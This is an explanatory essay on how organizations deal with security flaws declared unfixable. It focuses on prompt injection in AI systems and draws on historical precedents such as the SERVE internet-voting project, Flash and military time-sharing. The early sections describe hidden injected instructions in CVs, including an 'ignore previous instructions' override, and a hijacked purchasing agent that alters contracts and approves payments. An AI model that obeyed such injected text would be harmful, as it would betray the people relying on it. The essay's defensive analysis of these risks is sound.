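# How organizations respond when a security flaw is declared unfixable in principle

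## What an unfixable flaw is, and the three ways to respond

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone puts an instruction into text that an AI system reads, and the system follows it. Suppose a recruiter uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate adds a line in white type on a white page, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The recruiter doesn't see the line, but the model reads it along with the rest of the CV and may well follow it.

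David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), uses this example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* to explain why such attacks may never be "totally mitigated". The NCSC, the government's authority on computer security, published the post on 8 December 2025. (It does not publish David C's surname, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency warns LLMs will always be vulnerable to prompt injection*.) Experts have reached similar conclusions about older technologies, including processors, email, office documents that contain programs, and industrial control equipment. Each time, the organizations that depended on the technology had to decide what to do about a flaw they could not fix.

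Candidates do hide text in CVs, though mostly not in the form the NCSC describes. In The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), recruiter Natalie Park says she finds hidden text almost every week. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 CVs from the recruitment software company hireEZ and found hidden injections in 2,030 of them, about 1%. More than nine in ten of these contained no command, only hidden lists of skills or invented experience. Applicants were already doing this in 2019, before screening by language models became common. It is less clear how often the trick works. Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, reports that the researchers chose, on ethical grounds, not to test whether the hidden text changed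 hiring outcomes.

### Bugs, flaws and patches

Organizations deal with most security problems by patching, which means changing installed software to correct a fault. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022), in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), point out that only a patch or a newer version removes a vulnerability completely without also removing functions.

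*Avoiding the top 10 software security design flaws* (Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues, 2014) uses "bug" for a mistake in implementing a design and "flaw" for a mistake in the design itself. Patches suit bugs, but even code that correctly implements a flawed design is insecure.

Some design flaws nevertheless have a complete remedy. Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. Many websites used to build these commands by pasting in a visitor's text, so a visitor who typed SQL instead of a name could read or alter the whole database. Arce and colleagues trace such attacks to the mixing of data and control instructions in a single string. The remedy, called a parameterized query, gives the database the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command. This removed the flaw while letting the websites work as before.

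A flaw is unfixable in principle when it follows from how a whole class of systems works, so that no patch can remove it while the system keeps its function. David C considers prompt injection unfixable in this sense because a language model has no separate channel for commands and only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far.

The remaining option is mitigation, meaning any measure that makes an attack rarer, harder or less harmful without removing its cause. Writers use the term loosely. Souppaya and Scarfone count patching as a form of mitigation, and David C uses "totally mitigated" to mean what most people would call fixed.

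Zhang and colleagues built a mitigation for CVs. Their software looks for text that a machine can extract from the file but a person could not see on the page, such as one-point type, and a language model then judges whether someone hid it on purpose. By the team's estimate about 86% of the CVs it flagged did contain an injection. The team also tried three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 CVs, 100 of them with injections. Two of these found seven and five of the hundred. The third found 87, but raised so many false alarms that fewer than one in a hundred of its flags was right. (The hundred were CVs that the team's own tools had already caught, which tilts the comparison.)

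Even the better tool does not remove the cause, because candidates can still add visible self-promotional text to sway the model. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled experiments in which such text, though it added no qualifications, reliably raised a candidate's rank when few candidates used it and the CVs were of similar quality. When quality varied, the text had less effect, though it occasionally lifted a weaker candidate above a stronger one.

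Residual risk is the risk that remains after all mitigations are in place, a definition that agrees with NIST's glossary. Some residual risk is normal. The Internet Security Glossary, as quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, says that most systems have vulnerabilities but that this does not make them too flawed to use.

The installed base is the equipment, software and habits already in use, which any repair must either replace or work with. A fix that would be inexpensive during design can become very expensive once millions of people rely on the faulty version.

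### Four grounds for calling a flaw unfixable

Experts who call a flaw unfixable may mean different things. Sometimes they have a mathematical proof. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, showed that defence against viruses is infeasible in large classes of systems, and *Cure of Computer Viruses* contains a short version of the central argument. Suppose a program D could examine any other program and decide correctly whether it was a virus. An attacker could then write a program that runs D on itself, spreads if D classes it as harmless, and infects nothing if D classes it as a virus. D is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

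That proof rules out only a perfect detector. It still allows a scanner that misses some viruses or raises some false alarms, and the practical lesson is that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" (Evans, 2017, *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*).

In other cases, the flaw comes from the same design that makes the system valuable. Modern processors get much of their speed from speculative execution, in which they guess what a program will do next and start on it early. The Spectre attacks recover secrets from the traces those guesses leave. A manufacturer could leave out speculative execution, but the chip would be much slower.

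Email's original rules let a sender put any address in the "from" line. Nobody can fix this alone because the standard is shared, and a company that refused all mail sent under those rules would stop receiving mail from everyone who still followed them.

Many industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and production lines, carry out any command that reaches them. Safer equipment exists, but installing it is slow and expensive because it means stopping a plant and scrapping machinery that its owners expected to use for decades. Souppaya and Scarfone plan for such "unpatchable assets" as a separate category. In their sample entry, old industrial equipment has no software to patch and is protected by network isolation and physical security. They rate the impact of a compromise as high.

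Strictly speaking, only a proof shows that a flaw is unfixable in principle, and it applies only where its assumptions hold. The other grounds can change, since engineers may find another way to get the same speed, a large enough group may move to a new email standard together, and old controllers eventually wear out. So a manager who hears that a flaw is unfixable needs to know which ground the speaker means, because that determines what could change and who could change it. The usual argument that language models have an unfixable flaw is based on their design. They are useful because they take instructions in ordinary language, which an attacker can also write.

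### Three responses

Souppaya and Scarfone list four ways an organization can respond to a vulnerability: accept the risk, mitigate it, transfer part of it (to an insurer, for instance), or avoid it by removing the vulnerable system. When no patch exists, organizations in practice choose among three responses.

An organization can decline to deploy the system, or withdraw it if it is already running. David C writes that a task too sensitive for the remaining risk "may not be a good use case" for a language model. For example, a recruiter who takes this view would read the CVs personally instead of giving them to a model.

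Or it can deploy the system within hard limits on what the system can reach and do. These limits are enforced outside the vulnerable component, so they hold even when an attack succeeds. Six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend this approach for AI agents, which are language models that can act through tools, for example by sending email or running code. Their guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Under such limits, the recruiter's tool may score a CV but cannot send an invitation or open the payroll, and a person makes the decision. Kingery reports that humans make all the final screening decisions at hireEZ.

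The remaining response is to deploy the system and manage the losses. The organization gives the system the access and powers it needs to be useful, uses filters and training to reduce successful attacks, watches for misuse, and covers the losses from attacks that still succeed. Under this approach, the recruiter's tool invites candidates by itself, and the firm accepts an occasional wasted interview. Mick McNeil, who runs the agent-platform company Deliverance AI, said in *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin, 2026) that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection" and that banks remain accountable for their agents. Vendors benefit from this view, but it could still be correct.

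Hard limits and loss management both involve mitigations, and many organizations will combine them. A hard limit caps the damage a successful attack can do. Loss management relies on measures such as filters, which reduce the number of successful attacks but don't limit the damage from the worst one.

The worst outcome for a CV tool is minor. The agencies describe a more serious case, in which a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. Security specialists call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its privileges tricks it into using them. David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable" deputies, so designers should assume an attacker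 can do whatever the model's tools can do.

An organization may change its response to the same system over time. It might switch a tool off after an incident, bring it back with restrictions, and loosen these as confidence returns or budgets tighten. Souppaya and Scarfone expect such changes, and recommend that organizations settle in advance how they will decide to switch plans as their understanding of the risk changes. They also observe that an organization that does nothing about the risk of its software accepts that risk by default. A firm that never discusses prompt injection has thus chosen to deploy and bear the losses, but without managing them.

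### Where the responses divide

Part of the disagreement is over how strong the claim is. David C writes in one sentence that it is "very possible" prompt injection will never be fully mitigated, and in another that the risk "can't be mitigated". CyberScoop's headline was that models "will always be vulnerable". In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, used the milder phrase "unresolved problem", as Poireault reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026). There are now proofs as well, but they are limited in scope. The one in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) covers only current designs, and the one in *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) covers only one kind of protective wrapper. The wording matters to anyone deciding whether to deploy, because waiting for a new design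 is reasonable if one might remove the flaw, but means giving up the technology if none can.

People also disagree about whether partial fixes hold. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) rejects the common argument that a mitigation that works 99% of the time is good enough because no security fix is perfect. Parameterized queries are a perfect fix when correctly applied, and he argues that no activity that relies on a database would be safe if they stopped only 99% of attacks. His objection is strongest where attackers can keep retrying without penalty, since they can rephrase an injected instruction endlessly. It is weaker where a failed attempt has consequences for the attacker, as when Park rejects candidates whose hidden text she finds. Spectre is a long-running test of partial fixes under persistent attack.

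The losses also fall unevenly. When a hidden line wins someone an interview, the employer wastes an hour, but the honest candidate who would have had the place loses far more and never finds out. An employer who counts only the hour will think the losses are manageable. Forged email likewise mostly harms people who had no say in the system's design.

People who want to deploy now and tighten security later assume that defaults can change after adoption. The history of SQL injection partly supports them. According to David C, the attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were already a core part of many websites but few sites had protected themselves, and better defaults came only after a decade of break-ins and leaks. David C fears the same will happen as companies build generative AI into most of their applications. Microsoft's long effort to restrict macros, the small programs inside office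 documents, is a closer test of whether a vendor can change a default that its customers rely on.

Hard limits depend on keeping a vulnerable system isolated from the people, networks or data that an attacker could use to reach it. In the agencies' purchasing example, the company reviewed the agent's permissions once, at the start, and other agents gradually came to trust its output without anyone deciding to remove a barrier. Operators of industrial equipment have relied on isolation for decades, and their experience is directly relevant to whether limits around AI agents will survive ordinary business pressure.

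All of this assumes that the precedents fit AI agents, a point on which NCSC publications differ in emphasis. The joint guidance, which the NCSC co-wrote, advises organizations to handle AI security within their established frameworks because AI systems are fundamentally IT systems. David C, writing on the NCSC's site, calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads experienced engineers to expect a fix like the one they already know. Both can be right if the older cases are a useful guide to managing the risk but a poor guide to removing it.

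## The case for not deploying, and systems that were stopped

The argument for refusing to deploy a system with an unfixable flaw is that some risk remains for as long as the system is in use. For certain tasks, a single successful attack does severe or permanent harm, so even a low rate of success is too high. Withdrawal also gets harder each year as staff arrange their work around the system and other software comes to depend on it, so the time to refuse is before adoption. An organization that waits can still adopt the system if a remedy appears, but after adopting it, the organization may be unable to withdraw.

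Arithmetic supports Willison's objection to defences that stop 99% of attacks. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and 300 tries raise the chance to 95%. Real attackers also learn from their failures, which improves their odds. A firm can accept that risk if each successful attack loses it an hour's work, but a hospital can't undo a leak of patient records.

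The case for not deploying depends on the assumption that a company loses little by refusing. A company that refuses gives up whatever the system would have earned or saved, and its staff may turn to something less safe. It also has to decide how bad a harm must be to justify refusal, and the people who argue for refusal today disagree about this.

### Who argues for refusal today

In December 2025 Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on technology, told its clients to block AI browsers, which are web browsers with a built-in AI agent, such as Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. Its analysts Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts wrote that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now*.

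Gartner defines an AI browser as one with a sidebar that can summarize or answer questions about the page on screen, and the ability to act for the user on websites, including those that require a login. The sidebar sends page contents, open tabs and browsing history to the vendor's servers. Gartner calls the resulting loss of data "irreversible and untraceable", as quoted in Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban*. The ability to act exposes the user to prompt injection, since any web page may contain instructions for the agent. Gartner ranks this as the main new threat to such browsers.

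Several other dangers on Gartner's list do not involve attackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* mentions agents that book the wrong flights through faulty reasoning, and employees who tell the browser to complete their security training for them. Fixing prompt injection would therefore not be enough to end the block.

Gartner presents the block as temporary, but it expects companies to need "years, not months" just to understand the risks, according to the technology site Thurrott. Organizations with a low tolerance for risk may have to keep the block longer. Gartner advises companies that want to lift it to assess the AI service behind the browser and teach staff to keep sensitive pages closed while the assistant is running. Two executives who spoke to TechNewsWorld doubted that customers can do the assessment. Will Tran of the security company Spin.AI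 said that vendors won't let customers audit their models, and Akhil Verghese of the AI consultancy Krazimo said that terms of service can change at any time. If they are right, a cautious company has no obvious way to end the block.

David C of the NCSC would instead decide task by task, based on whether each task can tolerate the residual risk. A company might then keep an agent away from its payment system but let one summarize public web pages, whereas Gartner would block the browser for both. David C also warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, so a company that buys a filter would still have to make this decision. His position overlaps with that of the security agencies that would confine agents to low-risk tasks, but he is more explicit that companies will sometimes have to decide against deployment.

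### Organizations that blocked agents

Some organizations had already reached this conclusion before Gartner published its advice. *With AI browsers, IT pros consider a severe strategy* (Hurley, 2025) reports that by November 2025 Jason Rebholz, who runs the agent-security company Evoke Security, had seen organizations refusing AI browsers or leaning that way. He said this was because security teams could see almost nothing of what the browsers were doing, so they could only allow or forbid them. He recommended forbidding them for the time being, though he thought the risks looked low at that point.

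Mid Sweden University's *Agentic AI browsers ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, and Dia are not permitted* (2026) bans the three browsers on the university's devices and on private devices that staff use for work through its network, cloud services or remote connections. The university's main concern is that the browser gets the same access as the user, so a mistake or an attack can reach its documents and internal systems. Staff may still use approved AI services in which they choose what to enter and which have no direct access to their browser or files.

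Other bans targeted OpenClaw, an agent launched in November 2025 that people direct through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. It can clear an inbox, check its user in for a flight and run commands on the user's computer. Gartner called its risks "unacceptable" and its design "insecure by default", according to Security Boulevard's *The ‘Absolute Nightmare’ in Your DMs* (2026). The South Korean technology companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun banned it, according to the OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organization's log of AI incidents.

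In March 2026, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received warnings against installing OpenClaw on office devices. The notices varied in severity, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report that relies on unnamed people familiar with them. Some forbade employees to install OpenClaw even on personal phones that used the company's network, while others only required prior approval. Meanwhile, local governments from Shenzhen to Wuxi were offering subsidies worth millions of yuan to companies that built on OpenClaw, and Tencent and Alibaba were releasing their own versions.

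These cases show that refusal is a realistic option for large organizations, but not how common it is or how well employees comply. Some managers did the opposite. Anthony Oren, chief executive of Nero Consulting, told Hurley that he encourages his staff to use Atlas, teaches them about the risks, and blocks specific apps only when security makes it absolutely necessary.

### Do bans push use out of sight?

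The usual objection to bans is that employees evade them. TechRepublic's *OpenClaw, the Fastest-Adopted Software Ever, Is Also a Security Blind Spot* argues that a ban only hides the technology's use from the organization. Employees use OpenClaw because it saves them hours, so if the company blocks it on managed machines, they will run it on personal laptops connected to the same email and Slack accounts. Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, which sells security training, told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans "are rarely sustainable long-term strategies".

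Surveys support part of this. Gartner (2025) asked 302 cybersecurity leaders between March and May 2025, and 69% of organizations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals and found unknown AI agents in 82% of enterprises. (Token Security, which sells tools for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.)

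Neither survey can show that bans make matters worse. Gartner's figure includes organizations that only suspect violations as well as those with evidence, and it doesn't measure how many employees in each organization broke the rule. A company where nine in ten people obey a ban would still be among the 69%. The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed enterprises in general, not just those with bans, so its result suggests that agents also go unnoticed where nobody has forbidden them. Testing the objection would require comparing total use and total losses at similar organizations with and without a ban.

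Personal laptops are still a gap, but an employer can narrow it. Rebholz advises companies to allow access to sensitive information, including email and Slack, only from approved and monitored devices. An employee could still run an agent at home, but the agent would have no access to the company's data.

A harder problem for companies that refuse agents is that agents also arrive inside software they already use. The Security Boulevard article on Gartner's ban, an opinion piece that recommends several security vendors by name, cites Microsoft 365 Copilot in Word and Outlook and agents in Slack, Zoom and Salesforce. "You can ban Comet and Atlas, but you cannot ban Microsoft," its author writes. Thurrott notes that Microsoft Edge, which comes free with Windows, already counts as an AI browser under Gartner's definition. The argument for refusing early still holds, but the early period may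 be short, and a supplier may end it by adding an agent in an update.

### SERVE, the internet vote that the Pentagon cancelled

The clearest precedent for refusing to deploy a system is an American internet voting project. Soldiers and citizens abroad often struggle to return paper ballots in time, so the US Defense Department's Federal Voting Assistance Program (FVAP) commissioned the Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment (SERVE). The consulting company Accenture and its subcontractors built SERVE, which cost $22 million. In the 2004 primaries and general election, eligible voters from 50 counties in seven states were to register and vote from any Windows computer with an internet connection. FVAP expected up to 100,000 votes that year and hoped eventually to serve about six million people.

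FVAP also assembled a panel of outside experts to review the system. Four of them, David Jefferson, Aviel Rubin, Barbara Simons and David Wagner, published their own report, *A Security Analysis of the Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment (SERVE)*, on 20 January 2004. They recommended shutting down development immediately. The Register (2004) quoted their view that internet voting posed a "serious and unacceptable risk" of election fraud.

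A better design could have corrected some of the faults they complained about. SERVE's software was secret, for instance, and the central server briefly held each ballot in readable form, so an administrator could have looked at it. The four worried more about weaknesses outside the project's control, which they explained later that year in a journal article, *Analyzing Internet voting security* (Jefferson, Rubin and colleagues, 2004).

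SERVE's greatest weakness was the voter's own computer. Election officials can inspect the voting machines at a polling place, but they can't inspect every computer in homes and internet cafés. A virus could change a vote before the computer encrypted it, so encrypting the vote on its way to the server would not prevent tampering. The voter would see nothing wrong, and SERVE kept no voter-checked paper record for officials to recount.

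An attacker could also put a fake voting site between the voter and the real one, watch how each person voted, and forward to SERVE only the votes the attacker liked, while all the voters believed they had voted. Or an attacker could flood the servers with traffic on election day. A lone teenager had disrupted CNN, Yahoo and eBay this way in February 2000, and a similar attack had hit an internet election in Canada in 2003. One person in any country might affect tens of thousands of votes, whereas fraud with paper ballots usually stays small because it requires many people.

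Jefferson and colleagues concluded that no design change or bug fix in SERVE could remove these vulnerabilities, because they came from the architecture of the internet and the PC. This was a claim about the technology already in use, not a mathematical proof. The conclusion would change, they said, if much of the security in PCs and the internet were redesigned and replaced, or if there were an unforeseen breakthrough. They had looked for a safer variant and found none that still let people vote from their own machines. They suggested starting instead from voting kiosks that would avoid both the internet and unsecured PCs.

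The project's engineers knew about the dangers. The *Threat Risk Assessment* that FVAP wrote for the project and published in 2015 starts from the position that SERVE has risks "like any endeavor" and that the team should mitigate them "where feasible". Jefferson and colleagues praised the team's skill and thought no other team would do better, but they disagreed with it about whether an election could tolerate the remaining risk. They thought the probability of a successful attack was impossible to estimate, and gave more weight to how easy the attacks were and how much an attacker could gain.

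They also rejected a trial as a compromise. If no attack were detected, the trial would look like proof of safety, even though the best attacks leave no trace. More states would then join, making the next election a more valuable target, and attackers would have longer to prepare. Organizers of the Michigan Democratic caucuses had already cited SERVE to justify their own internet voting before SERVE had collected any votes. The same reasoning applies to any pilot of a system with hidden failures, including an AI agent whose logs look normal after an attack.

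The Pentagon gave in within weeks, when Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy defense secretary, decided that the department would not use SERVE in 2004 because it could not guarantee the legitimacy of the votes.

The demand that had produced SERVE remained after the Pentagon refused to deploy it. In 2006, only weeks before the November election, FVAP introduced another online system to help the same voters register and vote. Jefferson, Rubin and colleagues (2006) complained in *Internet Voting Revisited* that the Defense Department had ignored security warnings from its own internal review. In 2009 Congress gave overseas voters a safer form of help by requiring states to send out blank ballots electronically and at least 45 days before a federal election. But many states also came to accept completed ballots by email or fax from some voters abroad, which has several of SERVE's weaknesses and fewer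 of its protections.

### Estonia went ahead, and Switzerland set a cap

Because the Pentagon cancelled SERVE, nobody found out whether anyone would have attacked it. The closest test is Estonia, which introduced internet voting in its 2005 local elections. About 2% of voters used it that year, and in the 2023 parliamentary election just over half of all votes were cast online.

Estonia's online voting system addresses some of the objections to SERVE. Estonians sign their votes with a chip on a state identity card, so an attacker can't vote in someone's name with a stolen password alone. Voters can vote again online or on paper, and only the last valid choice counts, which makes buying a vote less worthwhile. Since 2013 they have also been able to check on a phone that the server received the right vote, and about one online voter in twenty does. An attacker who altered 100 votes without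 knowing who would check would have about a 0.6% chance of escaping every check. But a phone check can't reveal tampering on the server after the vote has arrived.

A team of outside experts that included J. Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan observed Estonia's 2013 election, built a copy of the internet voting system in a laboratory, and attacked both the voter's computer and the servers. In *Security Analysis of the Estonian Internet Voting System* (2014), the team advised Estonia to stop using the system. Estonian officials rejected the advice.

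Nobody has shown that an attack changed an Estonian result. Nearly two decades of elections in which some voters checked their votes are better evidence than the single unverified trial that Jefferson and colleagues feared people would trust. It is still hard to tell how far this evidence would have applied to an American presidential election, which is a far more valuable target.

Estonia also shows how adopting a system limits later choices. In 2017 researchers found a weakness in the chips of about 750,000 identity cards. The government went ahead with internet voting in that October's local elections, and suspended the affected cards' certificates only in November, when it had a software update ready. People used the same cards for banking, taxes and health records, so switching them off would have interrupted those services as well as voting.

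Since 2004, 15 Swiss cantons have offered internet voting to part of their electorates in more than 300 trials, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery. Swissinfo's *Government to run audit on Swiss Post e-voting system* recounts that Geneva gave up its system in 2018 because of the cost, and that Swiss Post shelved another in 2019. Researchers reading Swiss Post's published code had found that a dishonest operator could alter votes and still produce a seemingly valid proof of an honest count. Engineers could correct that flaw, but not the insecurity of voters' home computers.

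The Swiss send each voter a paper sheet by post with a different code for every possible answer. After the vote, the screen shows the code for the answer that the server received, and the voter compares it with the sheet. If a virus on the voter's home computer changes a "no" to a "yes", it can't display the code for "no", so a careful voter will notice. The virus can still record how the person voted, and the codes don't protect against a flood of traffic.

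Swiss online voting trials resumed in June 2023 under new rules. At most 30% of a canton's electorate and 10% of the national electorate may vote online, though Swiss citizens abroad and voters with disabilities don't count towards these limits (Swiss Federal Chancellery, *E-voting*). Independent experts must also examine each system. The caps limit how many votes an attack could affect and keep most people used to voting another way.

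In March 2026, officials in Basel-Stadt could not decrypt 2,048 online votes because of irregularities with the USB sticks they needed to open the ballot box. Swissinfo reports that the failure was unrelated to the Swiss Post system used in three other cantons, which continued their trials. Prosecutors said they had found grounds for an initial suspicion of electoral fraud, according to an earlier Swissinfo report. Basel-Stadt suspended online voting until the end of the year. It could do so with little disruption because most of its voters had never voted online.

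### Flash, which took a decade to remove

Adobe Flash was a browser plug-in that played video, animations and games, and much of the web depended on it for years. People kept finding security holes in it that attackers could exploit. Adobe could patch each hole, so Flash did not have a flaw that was unfixable in principle, but many security specialists came to doubt that new holes would ever stop appearing.

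Apple never allowed Flash on the iPhone, which went on sale in 2007. In his April 2010 open letter, *Thoughts on Flash*, Steve Jobs cited Flash's poor security record, crashes, effect on battery life and poor fit with touch screens. He also didn't want another company's software coming between Apple and app developers. Apple therefore had a commercial interest in refusing Flash, and security alone might not have been enough to make it refuse.

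Apple's refusal to allow Flash on iPhones affected far more than its own phones. Website owners who wanted to reach iPhone users had to offer video and animation in HTML5, a set of open standards that browsers could run without a plug-in. Adobe stopped developing Flash for mobile browsers in 2011. Google reported that about 80% of desktop Chrome users visited a page with Flash each day in 2014, and that 17% did by July 2017.

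Adobe announced that month that it would stop distributing and updating Flash at the end of 2020, saying open standards could now do most of what Flash did. Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Facebook coordinated their own plans with the announcement. Some users were still not ready after three years' notice. In January 2021, South Africa's tax authority released its own browser so taxpayers could still open its remaining Flash forms.

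### What made stopping possible

No one depended on SERVE when the Pentagon cancelled it. No one depended on Flash on the iPhone in 2007 either, because the phone was new. Cancelling SERVE and keeping Flash off the iPhone were therefore quick and easy. On desktop computers, hundreds of millions of people depended on Flash, and Adobe withdrew it only after years of preparation, when most websites had stopped using it.

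Both systems also had substitutes. Overseas voters could still vote by post, though it was slow, and web developers could move from Flash to HTML5. HTML5 was a poor substitute when Apple refused to support Flash, but it improved partly because of that refusal. If Apple had waited for a perfect replacement, there would have been less pressure to build one.

In each case one organization could make the decision and enforce it. The Defense Department owned SERVE, Apple controlled what ran on the iPhone, and Adobe owned Flash, although Adobe needed the browser makers to remove it from people's computers.

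A single employer considering an AI browser today is in a similar position. It can decide for its own devices and accounts, its staff can keep using an ordinary browser with a separate chatbot, and few of its processes depend on the agent yet. A whole industry or country is in a much weaker position. Many companies make agents, anyone can install an open-source one, and no single company can retire them all as Adobe retired Flash. China's mixture of bans and subsidies suggests that even a powerful central government may find it hard to keep to one policy.

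### Famous flaws are a biased sample

The well-known cases are poor evidence of how often organizations refuse to deploy a system with an unfixable flaw, because people choose these examples from systems that survived. Processors, email, office macros and industrial controllers all stayed in use after experts warned about them. A product that a company rejected after an early security review leaves no long record of attacks and repairs, and usually no public record at all. SERVE is an exception because its reviewers published their report.

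Suppose experts declared twenty systems unfixable, organizations dropped fifteen before launch, and the other five spread worldwide. A historian who collected famous flaws would find the five and might conclude that organizations never refuse to deploy, even though they had refused in three-quarters of the cases. The historian would also underestimate the danger, because a system whose flaw caused ruinous losses early on would probably have disappeared, and the systems still in use would tend to be those with tolerable flaws.

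When a system is stopped, nobody can observe what harm it would have done. SERVE might have run for twenty years without a serious attack, or an attacker might have altered an election in its first year. A fairer study would list every system that experts declared unfixable over some period and follow each one from the date of the warning, whether or not it became famous. Without such a list, the history of surviving systems can show how organizations cope with flaws after adoption, but not how often adopting them was the right decision.

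## The case for deploying only within hard limits

People who favour hard limits assume that an attacker will eventually take control of the vulnerable component, so they design the rest of the system to limit what the attacker can do with it. A company that does this doesn't need to know how often attacks succeed. If an agent has no access to the payroll, an attacker can't reach the payroll through it, however many times they try.

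Industrial plants isolate their control networks for this reason, and browser makers applied the same idea after Spectre by separating websites from one another. The first large precedent dates from the 1960s, when the US military started sharing computers.

### What the military could not secure

Early military computers ran one job at a time. Staff kept the machine in a locked room, ran a secret job, removed the tapes and started the next one. Time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once from terminals elsewhere, made far better use of an expensive machine. But as Weissman (1969) points out in *Security Controls in the ADEPT-50 Time-Sharing System*, it also put users, programs and files with different levels of secrecy on the same machine at the same time.

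When a large contractor proposed selling time on an IBM mainframe that it also used for a classified aircraft project, the Defense Department discovered that it had no policy on such sharing (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997). *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, which recounts the episode, also quotes a 1967 speech in which Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency said that a shared computer's designers had to consider users' programs "to be hostile".

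A task force under Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation then studied the problem for the department and reported its findings in the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), usually called the Ware report. The task force concluded that existing technology could protect a closed system, in which every user had a security clearance and worked at a guarded terminal over protected lines, but not an open system, which also admitted people without clearances on unprotected lines. One reason was that operating systems were too large to test under every possible condition. Protection also became harder as users were allowed to do more, from running a few fixed queries to writing any program they liked.

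The department's rules at the time prohibited shared systems altogether. The task force wanted to allow them within hard limits so that contractors and military centres could gain experience.

Some commands needed more than a closed system. The Military Airlift Command mostly carried ordinary cargo and passengers but occasionally flew secret missions with the same aircraft and crews, and it wanted staff without clearances to use the same computers. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how requests like this one led the Air Force to commission a second study. Its results, known as the Anderson report, appear in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972).

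Anderson's panel found that a user who could write programs could take over almost any system on the market. Every known attempt by test teams to break into a system had succeeded. After one break-in, the system's owner and manufacturer made more than 250 changes to it over six months, which took 10 to 15 person-years of work. A new attempt then succeeded with less than one person-week of work. The panel estimated that repairing a system's known flaws cost about $500,000 and raised the price of a break-in from $3,000 to $8,000. It called such patching "futile" for keeping secrets from users without clearance for them.

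The panel thought the flaw could be fixed in principle. It described the problem as "neither hopeless nor solved" and blamed designers who had never expected a deliberate attack. It thought a complete redesign would block the attacks but would probably cost more than $10 million for each type of system. The flaw was therefore in the systems already in use, and hard limits were a way to keep working until better computers arrived.

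### How the military coped, and what it cost

Anderson lists the limits then in use. Some Air Force sites bought separate computers for separate kinds of work. Others ran different kinds of work on one computer at different times, and erased all traces of the classified work before letting other users back on. They often did the classified work at night, when they could disconnect the remote terminals. A third method was to admit only people cleared for the most secret item on the machine, even if they never worked with it. Users then couldn't steal secrets they weren't cleared to see, though a spy with the right clearance could still do damage.

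The panel estimated that these practices raised the cost of a system by 10% to more than 100%, and by about 40% on average. They accounted for roughly $100 million of the $347 million that the Air Force spent on computing each year. The panel was asking for about $8 million to develop a secure system, so it had a reason to estimate high. But the estimate leaves out some problems, such as information that arrived late or incomplete because staff had to carry it between machines by hand.

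### Why certified systems failed to sell

The panel wanted to replace separate machines with a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. It had to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to test completely. A fault elsewhere in the operating system would then not expose secrets. One Honeywell system of the time failed this standard badly. It normally confined each program to its own area of memory, but it lifted that restriction whenever the operating system, which had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, acted on a user's behalf.

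Developing such a system was slow. The Air Force's main project collapsed in 1976 when its funding ran out. In 1983 the Defense Department published the Orange Book, a set of criteria for rating commercial products in seven classes from D up to A1. For an A1 rating, a manufacturer had to prove mathematically that its design obeyed a formal model of security. Officials expected manufacturers to start in the lower classes and work their way up.

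By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached any of the top three classes, according to Lipner. One of them, Honeywell's SCOMP, sold fewer than 30 copies in its original version and never broke even. The computer maker Digital conceived a secure system for its VAX machines in 1981 but didn't begin full trials with outside users until late 1989. By then the hardware was out of date, the software didn't support Ethernet, and many customers had moved from shared computers to individual workstations. Digital cancelled the system in 1990. Lipner, the manager responsible, says there were too few buyers. He also complained that export controls would have blocked many sales.

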